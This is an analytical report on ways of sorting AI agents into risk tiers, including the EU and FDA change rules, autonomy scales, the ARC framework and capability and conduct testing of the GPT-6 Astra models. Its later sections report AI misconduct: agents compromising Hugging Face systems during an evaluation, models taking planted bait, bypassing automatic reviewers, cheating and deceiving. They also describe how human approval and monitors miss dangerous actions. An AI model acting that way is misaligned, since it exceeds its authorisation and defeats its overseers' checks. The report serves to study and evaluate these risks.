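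The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar approach for medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. For example, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain a sepsis detector on new hospital data and release it only if it still catches at least 95% of cases in a fixed test set. The guidance covers both manual and automatic updates, as well as updates that differ between sites.

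Memory files fit these rules less neatly than retraining does, because the two EU articles do not specify whether a system must change its weights to "learn". There are good reasons to treat notes that change later decisions as continued learning. They are learning in the textbook sense, and an agent that reads its own past output can fall into the kind of loop that Article 15(4) is meant to prevent. A provider might reply that the notes are ordinary data and that the system reading them has not changed, but that argument is weak when a note alters how the agent makes decisions.

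A person's edit to the system prompt may be a substantial modification even though the agent has not learned. The Act's definition covers a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake would not qualify, but removing an instruction to ask for approval might. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, as the three added instructions in Paliskara and colleagues' clinic simulation showed.

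The table applies the rules to five kinds of change. Its entries on notes, prompts and single conversations are interpretations, because the legal texts do not name these three.

| Change | Does the deployed system learn? | EU rules, if the system is high-risk | US change control plan, if it is a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains the model and releases a new version | No, the learning happens in the developer's training system | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Can cover planned retraining |
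| Software updates the weights during use | Yes | Articles 15(4) and 43(4) apply | Can cover automatic updates with set limits and tests |
| Agent writes notes that change later decisions | Yes, in the textbook sense | The same articles probably apply | Could cover specified kinds of note |
| Person edits the system prompt | No | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Could cover specified edits |
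| Agent adapts within one conversation | Only while the text remains | Probably part of the behaviour already assessed | Original testing should cover it |

The hardest part of a plan for memory files is limiting what the agent may write. A manufacturer can specify a retraining method and a test in advance, but it cannot list every sentence an agent might add to its notes. It could restrict the notes to fixed fields, such as a building's heating rate, reject values outside an approved range, and run standard tests before new entries take effect. Free-form notes are much harder to cover because a single sentence can change the agent's target, as the heating agent's note about 18 degrees did.

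## How does tiering by design and permissions work, and where does it fail?

Before an agent runs, an assessor can judge its design and permissions by reading its code, settings and documentation. A scoring rule then turns the findings into a tier. This takes little work, and software can enforce many of the limits that the tier assumes. The method fails when assessors score the same agent differently, when people approve actions without checking them, or when the agent's access grows after the assessment. It also tends to leave out how capable the model is.

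### Ranking by control over the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program's flow the model determines. The heating agent can illustrate the five levels. At the lowest level, the model writes a summary of the day's temperatures, and the program carries on the same way whatever the summary contains. At the second, the model's answer selects one of the developer's branches, such as turning the heater on or off. At the third, the model picks a function and its settings, such as running the heater for 40 minutes. At the fourth, it also decides what to do next and whether the loop continues. At the fifth, it writes new code, which the software then runs.

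This ladder is easier to apply than the textbook types. An assessor can usually tell from the source code whether the model's output controls the loop, but may have to examine the network to distinguish a goal-based agent from a reflex agent.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that nobody should build systems at the fifth level. They consider how a higher level would affect each of 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They do not compare accident rates between levels, so the claim rests on argument and examples. The argument is most convincing on security. Up to the fourth level, the developer decides which functions exist and can leave out any that contact outsiders. A fifth-level agent can write its own code, so it can build the missing function itself.

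A sandbox can restore the limit, because it confines the code the agent writes. Codex writes and runs its own commands, so it belongs on the fifth level of the ladder. But the paper's introduction defines fully autonomous agents as systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", and Codex in a tight sandbox does not fit that definition. A ban based on the ladder would therefore cover most coding agents, including many that a ban based on the definition would allow.

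The ladder also doesn't account for what the functions do. It places a model that chooses between "open" and "closed" for the main valve of a city's heating network on only the second level, while a model that writes and runs code to tidy a spreadsheet, with no access to anything else, is on the fifth.

### Reading autonomy from code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) consider both what an agent can affect and how it runs. They inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, and scored each as low, middle or high on five attributes. Two attributes concern impact: the actions available to the system and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: whether the exchanges between agents follow a fixed course or have a set end, how often the system consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

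The inspectors looked for particular settings in the code. For example, AutoGen has a parameter for human input, and an application scores low on autonomy if it sets this to "always" and high if it sets it to "never". Eight of the ten applications received the highest score for actions, because they could execute arbitrary code. Seven received the highest score for never consulting the user.

Three researchers scored the applications, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.64 overall, but only 0.30 for actions. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.30 means they agree 65% of the time. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so its settings do not show everything an application can do. This is a serious weakness,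 since almost any permission-based tier depends on what actions an agent can take.

Approval settings are also hard to interpret. An AutoGen application may have one agent that consults the user and several that work without human input. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on what kinds of action need approval.

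A larger exercise found that the choice of files can affect ratings more than the judge does. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate how well developers had engineered 30 public agents, including whether runs have a limit and whether the software protects passwords. These ratings didn't measure autonomy, but they were also based on code and documentation. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When they saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 stayed the same.

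For 12 of the agents, the judges could not settle on a level because they had not seen the necessary files. Naik and colleagues also award at most two of the seven "stripes" on their scale based on code and documentation alone. To get more, a developer has to demonstrate the safety features in actual runs.

### User roles and autonomy certificates

A developer can change how independently an agent works without changing its model or tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, therefore treat autonomy as a design decision and define five levels by the user's role. They imagine a user who asks for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

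- **Operator (L1).** The user plans the research, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising an article.
- **Collaborator (L2).** The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does most of the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent involves the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
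- **Observer (L5).** The agent does everything, and the user can only read the logs or press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to carry out intended actions, including through tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The user's role alone is therefore not enough to set a tier, because it leaves out what the agent could damage.

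*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five roles and adds a separate five-level scale for the reach of an agent's actions. It treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. For example, a manager's approval may prevent a mistaken payment, but it does not make the money easier to recover.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Any change to the specifications or the environment would require renewal, though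 minor updates could go through faster. Popular scaffolds release updates more than twice a day, so much would depend on which updates count as minor.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a test to support the certificates. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5. Otherwise, a standby user provides approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches the target. They accept code inspection as a low-effort first step but prefer this test to inspection alone, which does not capture how the user and the agent interact.

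The test partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. If the target is 80%, an agent with no approval step that completes only 60% of the tasks alone would not qualify as L5, even if its owner leaves it running unsupervised. Giving the agent a better model could raise its level without changing how it involves the user. Checking whether the agent stops and asks when its design requires it to would be a more direct test for a certificate.

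The levels are also hard to apply to real products, because one product can span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 deployed agents using public documents, and most covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent covered L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, was at L1 to L3 while a person designed the agent and at L5 once events such as a database change triggered it automatically.

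Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but the customer can change that. A certificate for the product would have to list its maximum level, L5, which would reveal little about its use by a customer who kept the approvals. Certifying each customer's configuration would be more informative but would require many more certificates.

### How ARC turns permissions into a tier

None of these proposals specifies which controls an organisation should apply to a given agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides a full procedure for choosing them. An assessor selects one of Feng's autonomy levels and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The table summarises the lowest and highest scores and includes Liu and colleagues' scores for a typical transaction agent.

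| Dimension | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 3 | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 |
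| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Does not combine data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 1 |
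| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 1 |

An agent is in tier 1 if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is in tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is in tier 3 if any score is 3 or its autonomy level is L5.

The recommended controls become stricter with each tier. For tier 1 they include documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. Tier 3 controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and the organisation's board may have to approve the deployment.

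Liu and colleagues write that the average helps to separate low risk from medium risk, but it never decides a tier. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, so the requirement that it be below 1.5 adds nothing. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score has already lifted the agent out of tier 1. Another rule lifts "borderline" agents at L3 or L4 to tier 2, but no set of scores is borderline. Apart from the L5 rule, the tier is simply the highest of the twelve scores:

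tier = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₂)

Of the 3^12, or 531,441, possible combinations of scores, only one gives tier 1, 4,095 give tier 2, and the other 99.2% give tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly across the combinations, but the lowest tier is very hard to reach. None of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score reaches it.

Even a programming tool that only suggests the next few lines of code is in tier 2, because it keeps some context during a session and may process confidential code. But Liu and colleagues' own table of coding assistants lists tier 1 as the expected result for such a tool. Since session memory scores 2, almost any language model agent that carries a transcript from step to step would start in tier 2.

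ARC collects some information that it does not use to calculate the tier. One checklist covers whether the system has a goal, perceives its environment, acts on it, works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a stopping condition. These questions are the closest ARC comes to the textbook types. Liu and colleagues include them to help users understand what kind of system they have, and state that the answers do not contribute directly to the tier. For coding assistants, ARC replaces this checklist with a list of 20 abilities, which it also leaves out of the calculation.

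No dimension measures the model's capability either. Suppose a company replaces the model in a coding agent with one that is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, but keeps the same tools, data and approvals. Liu and colleagues advise reassessing an agent when its capabilities change, but the new assessment would produce the same twelve scores. The scores could also stay the same after a change to the system prompt, even though editing a few instructions substantially changed what agents did in some of the scaffold experiments.

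### Rescoring the transaction agent

Because the highest score decides the tier, one scoring mistake can change it. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases, payments and insurance claims, but they give the typical one a 1 for action authority. In the rubric, a 1 means an agent can only read or advise, and a 3 means it has full authority to execute transactions.

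Changing this score from 1 to 3 raises the total from 15 to 17 and the average from 1.25 to 1.42. The average is still below 1.5, but the agent moves from tier 2 to tier 3. A company that followed the published example could skip third-party validation for an agent that spends its money.

The example mentions no limit on the agent's authority, such as a maximum it may spend. With such a limit, the authority would arguably not be "full", and a lower score of 2 might be reasonable, which would keep the agent in tier 2. But even a tightly limited agent that makes payments is not read-only. The persistence score of 2 also looks too low, because Liu and colleagues note that these agents can use account history kept across sessions, which fits the rubric's 3 for long-term memory.

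The published scores also produce an odd ranking. They put a decision support agent, which only gives advice, in tier 3 because it may use regulated data, but put the transaction agent, which acts on its own decisions, in tier 2. Liu and colleagues present their scores as illustrations and warn users to assess their own systems, but assessors are likely to copy worked examples when they are unsure how to apply a rubric.

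### Separating capability from permission

A scheme can account for an agent's capability without letting capability decide how much freedom the agent gets. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates each agent on two scales. The paper compares this to employment, where a person may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval.

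| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceive or do simple reasoning when called | Carry out a bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Recommend, while people carry out the actions |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carry out multi-step tasks under supervision |
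| 4 | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | Work towards a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Monitor, adapt and run a whole operation | Make decisions within policies that people set in advance |

An agent's capability level caps its allowed level, so a C3 agent may operate at A3 or below. Reviewers then choose the allowed level by considering the possible harm, whether people could reverse the actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system before deploying it.

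Zheng and colleagues apply the framework to two deployed systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it C4 but run it at A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that depends on it. A person monitors the results and approves consequential actions.

The second system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It searches records, interprets drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 but allow it only to advise, at A2. Nobody can easily check its conclusions against an independent answer, and engineers cannot undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is in the well.

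These decisions are sensible, and they show why capability should not set permission automatically. They also address a gap in ARC, since replacing the model could at least lead to a new capability rating. But the ceiling works poorly for simple systems that run unattended. The framework rates a spam filter C1 because it is a pattern recognition model, so it should run only when a person calls it, yet people leave spam filters running all day. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling.

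### Behaviour or routing?

Zheng and colleagues want their levels to depend on observable behaviour and decision-making authority instead of implementation details, so that the levels stay valid as the technology changes. The line between C3 and C4 is a good test of whether they succeed, because their two systems fall on opposite sides of it despite having similar designs. In both, a supervisor agent identifies the topic of a request and passes it to specialist agents.

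In the data system, the request "find and fix data gaps" goes first to a specialist that detects gaps, then to one that reads logs to find the cause, and finally to one that starts a repair. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialist C3 and the whole system C4, because the system breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them. The oil-field system sends each question to a single specialist, so they rate it C3.

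An outside observer could see this difference, but it comes from how the supervisor routes requests. Zheng and colleagues cite that routing to justify the C3 rating. They do not report giving the oil-field system a compound request, such as finding a failing pump, diagnosing the fault and sizing a replacement. Engineers might be able to make it handle one just by letting the supervisor call several specialists in turn. The rating would then rise to C4 with the same model and specialists, although the framework describes capability as inherent.

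A system can also carry out a chain of actions without planning it. If engineers had scripted the steps of detecting, diagnosing and repairing, the data system would handle that request in the same way, just as the heating controller with a stored table matched the one that calculated. A better test would give both systems goals that need sequences nobody had set up in advance. In the two examples, the line between C3 and C4 depends mainly on design.

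The classification made little practical difference here. A C3 rating would still have allowed the data system to run at A3, and a C4 rating would not have required the oil-field system to run above A2. In both cases, the agent's freedom depended on the possible consequences of its actions. The capability rating would matter more if a manager wanted to run the oil-field system at A4.

### Enforceable limits and human approval

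The best argument for basing tiers on permissions is that software can enforce permissions. If an agent can reach a database only through a read-only account, it cannot change the records, even if its prompt changes or an attacker takes control of it. A bank can cap an agent's spending in the same way. An organisation can set these limits before the agent first runs, without finding out whether it is goal-based.

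Human approval is less dependable, because it works only if people pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

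Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a classifier to review actions and block risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was promoting the feature, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any scheme that treats human approval as the safest arrangement. Under ARC, an agent gets the lowest autonomy score if a person is involved in every action, and a higher one if it acts while a person can intervene. In this experiment, human approval, which would get the lower score, let through far more dangerous commands than the automatic check.

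People seem to review some decisions more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A few approvals at important points may therefore provide better oversight than dozens of small ones. A scheme that records only whether an agent needs approval would not distinguish between the two.

### Subjective scores and changing permissions

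Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret ARC's dimensions differently, so they offer detailed rubrics and guidance and invite suggestions for better definitions. Unlike Cihon and colleagues, they do not report a test in which several assessors score the same agent. Such a test would be especially useful for ARC because its rule makes the tier sensitive to small errors. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error across twelve dimensions is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

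They also respond to the objection that ARC is too strict and could discourage useful products. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should cancel out one serious risk, and that early warnings give developers time to add safeguards. The first point is a good reason not to rely on an average, since regulated data does not become less sensitive because an agent has no long-term memory. But the rule also puts an advisory agent with medical records in the same tier as a self-driving car, so an organisation with few reviewers would need another way to decide which tier 3 system to examine first.

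Even accurate scores can become outdated when users change an agent's permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A security team might approve an agent expecting a person to check each command, and users might then gradually remove that check.

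This does not always mean that people have stopped supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. If so, the user's role, in Feng and colleagues' terms, changed without any change to the product.

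A vendor can change the permissions too. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans used the automatic check by default, unless the user had chosen another setting. An ARC assessment from July that recorded human approval for every action could have become wrong within weeks, even if the organisation using the agent had changed nothing.

Liu and colleagues accept that ARC is a static snapshot, and recommend repeating the assessment after any significant change to the agent's capabilities, tools or context. This works for changes the assessor hears about, such as a new connection to a payment system, but is less likely to catch a change made when a user clicks "don't ask again". An organisation could prevent some of these changes by locking the settings centrally, as Claude Code allows administrators to do. It could also regularly compare the agent's actual access with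 the approved record.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) builds a similar check into the tier itself. It uses an agent's configuration as initial evidence for one of five autonomy tiers, then uses observed behaviour to confirm that the agent operates as intended. A vendor's own claims are not sufficient evidence. An agent without a profile is classed as "unprofiled", and the organisation has to fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk.

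## How does tiering by tests and observed behaviour work, and where does it fail?

Under behaviour-based tiering, testers measure what a system does, compare the result with a threshold set in advance, and apply the safeguards attached to that threshold. This fills a large gap in design and permission scores, which can stay the same when a company installs a much more capable model. The method fails when testers do not bring out a system's full ability, when real conditions differ from test conditions, or when the test environment is faulty.

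### From a threat to a set of safeguards

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that link particular abilities to particular safeguards. The companies start by identifying a threat. For cybersecurity, OpenAI considers both that a malicious user could direct a model to attack well-protected systems and that the model could attack them without anyone's authorisation.

The company then writes a threshold, a description of the ability that would make the threat severe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at the top cyber level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. One is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. The other is devising and carrying out a new attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

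Tests provide evidence about these conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the benchmark was contaminated, so it built another from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unknown flaws during that test. In tests led by experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

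The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra came from a version with fewer restrictions, meant for approved security work. The default product refuses more requests, so it would have been a poor test of ability.

Since any test can miss something, companies also leave a safety margin. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it began strengthening safeguards before it confirmed the rating on September 1. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes alert thresholds in its tests that should trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them.

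The last step is applying safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the lower level, High. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved versions of the model. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities instead of removing them. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies have to weigh the benefit to defenders when they choose safeguards.

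The safeguards need separate tests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, so protection also depends on the classifiers and monitoring around the model.

Applying a capability threshold takes judgement at almost every step, whereas applying a legal compute threshold takes only arithmetic. Under these frameworks, the developer makes most of the judgements. At OpenAI, a group of staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Developers can also change the rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause from its policy. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI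 was revising its framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside tests partly check the developer's judgement. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them unaided. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest network so far, which represents a company doing sensitive research.

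GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours given in the title.

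Twelve successes in twelve runs leave little doubt about the ability, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of that record. The meaning of the success depends more on the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in detail. The table adds the likely effect of each condition.

| Condition | Likely effect |
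|---|---|
| No deliberately planted way in | Harder than the institute's earlier networks |
| Standard defences and an expert review of the design | Harder |
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Measures ability, not what the public product would do |
| Extra starting access because of a setup error | Easier |
| No security staff watching or responding | Easier, and leaves the ability to avoid detection untested |
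| No internet access | Probably harder |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |

The institute concludes that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result bears mainly on the second condition. The models received a high-level goal, found a route that nobody had planted, and built their own tools. The setup error weakens the claim that they did this from start to finish, because they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, though without login credentials. The institute plans to test outside and inside starts separately in its next version. One could also question how hardened a network is when nobody is defending it.

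The rating rests on more than this test. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months earlier, and the model's browser and operating-system attacks concern the first condition. The evidence on that condition is strong but not uniform. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware by the security company Irregular. The model's success rate on Hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. How much that matters depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean in the threshold, which the test scores don't determine.

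### What a model can do and what it chooses to do

Zero Energy measured capability. The models had instructions to break in, so their success is no evidence that they would do so unasked. Whether they would is a question of conduct, meaning how a system behaves when it has a chance to break a rule or exceed its task.

OpenAI ran separate conduct tests after agents in one of its cyber evaluations had compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. It gave models the hardest tasks from that evaluation and placed bait in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. Another test examined what a model did after an automatic reviewer blocked an action. The model passed if it stopped or found a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or bypassed the reviewer.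 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

The security startup Gray Swan compared a wider range of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra is in OpenAI's highest tier for cyber capability and has the best record in Gray Swan's conduct tests. The good record doesn't justify lowering the capability tier, because a malicious user may be directing the model, and a model that rarely misbehaves can still do great damage when it does. A weak model that cheats in half its runs may be harmless in a game but unacceptable in an accounts department. Averaging capability and conduct results would hide both the strong model's capacity for damage and the weak model's cheating.

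Cheating rates also depend on how the tester defines cheating. In its own tests, the AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A tester who also counted misleading reports of success would get a higher rate from the same runs. The same average can also describe different behaviour. With 25 scenarios of equal size, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A deployer could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it that one kind of task.

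Tests of a model's behaviour have already stopped a release. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, and it acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

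A permission score would not have revealed this problem, because GPT-6.1 Astra could have had the same tools and approvals as its predecessor. OpenAI's decision shows what conduct tests add. An outsider could check such a decision only if the company published the tests, the scores and the standard it required.

### Measuring agency inside the network

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring an agent's internal activations instead of waiting for its behaviour to reveal a problem. The paper treats agency as separate from intelligence and divides it into three dimensions: how rigidly the system holds its preferences, how independently it operates, and how long it persists with a goal.

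Their approach uses representation engineering, which looks for patterns in a network's activations that correspond to a trait. For goal persistence, researchers could collect texts in which an agent keeps working after a setback and similar texts in which it gives up. They would record the activations for both sets and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v, and the score for a new set of activations h is

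score = h · v

which is higher when the activations resemble those from the persistent texts. Researchers could also add or subtract some of v while the model runs, to make it more or less persistent. Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could use such measurements to limit agency in particular fields or set an overall ceiling, and that insurers could use them to set prices.

The idea is attractive because two agents can behave identically in a test and still choose their actions in different ways. But before a score could set a tier, tests would have to show that it predicts conduct in long tasks with tools, not just differences between short texts, and that it keeps its meaning after further training and in a different scaffold. Regulators would also need a common scale, because a score of 5 in one network has no obvious equivalent in another. A score might also reflect information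 that doesn't control the agent's actions. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, probes could read information from the activations, but this didn't establish that the information controlled the moves.

Outside auditors would also need access to the model's internals, which most do not have. A developer that knew the measure could train its model to score well on it without changing how the agent behaves. For now, activation measures are more useful for investigating an incident than for assigning a tier.

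### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers run 300 independent tasks and see no failures. The true failure rate might be zero, but it might also be low enough for 300 runs to miss. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound. If the agent then performs 10,000 similar tasks, the test result is compatible with about 100 failures.

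The table extends the calculation. The last column assumes that each run costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in 10,000 similar tasks, at the bound | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | $5,040 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $504,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $5.04 million |

Short tests use far fewer resources but need the same number of runs. A report that a model "never" did something is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

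The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 25 scenarios repeated 12 times each, and a model that fails a scenario once fails it every time. The repetitions then add no information, so the testers have only 25 observations. The upper bound rises from 1% to 11%, or about 1,100 failures in 10,000 tasks. Real repetitions usually add some information, but less than independent runs would, which is a reason to spend a testing budget on more scenarios before more repeats.

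It also assumes that testers notice every failure. The AI Security Institute uses a language model to search for cheating in long records of agents' reasoning and actions, and it treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If a monitor catches only half the failures, 300 runs with no detected failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2%, not 1%.

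Most importantly, the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. If 2% of the tasks in use had a feature the tests lacked, such as a tool that returns misleading errors, and the agent failed 30% of those tasks, that would add 60 failures in every 10,000 tasks. More runs of the original tests would make the estimate more precise for the conditions they cover, but would never reveal these failures.

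An attacker makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which an agent fails. A particular harmful prompt might come up by chance once in a million tasks, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. A new model version, a changed system prompt or an extra tool can also change the failure rate, so the old test result may not hold for the updated system.

### Low scores from weak testing

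A model can fail a capability test because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or an unhelpful prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, for example, do not establish that it lacks the ability. According to Thesis9, the institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Test results also depend on the number of attempts. The AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier and easier 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If that was its true success rate, testers who made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of concluding that the model could not complete the attack. The model completed 22 steps on average, and this partial progress would have given them a warning even if the attempt had failed.

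To elicit more of a model's ability, testers can try several prompts and scaffolds, allow many attempts, and increase the budget until results stop improving. They should also report how much effort they made. None of this proves that they found the model's limit, which is why the institute describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A safety margin has to cover any ability the tests missed.

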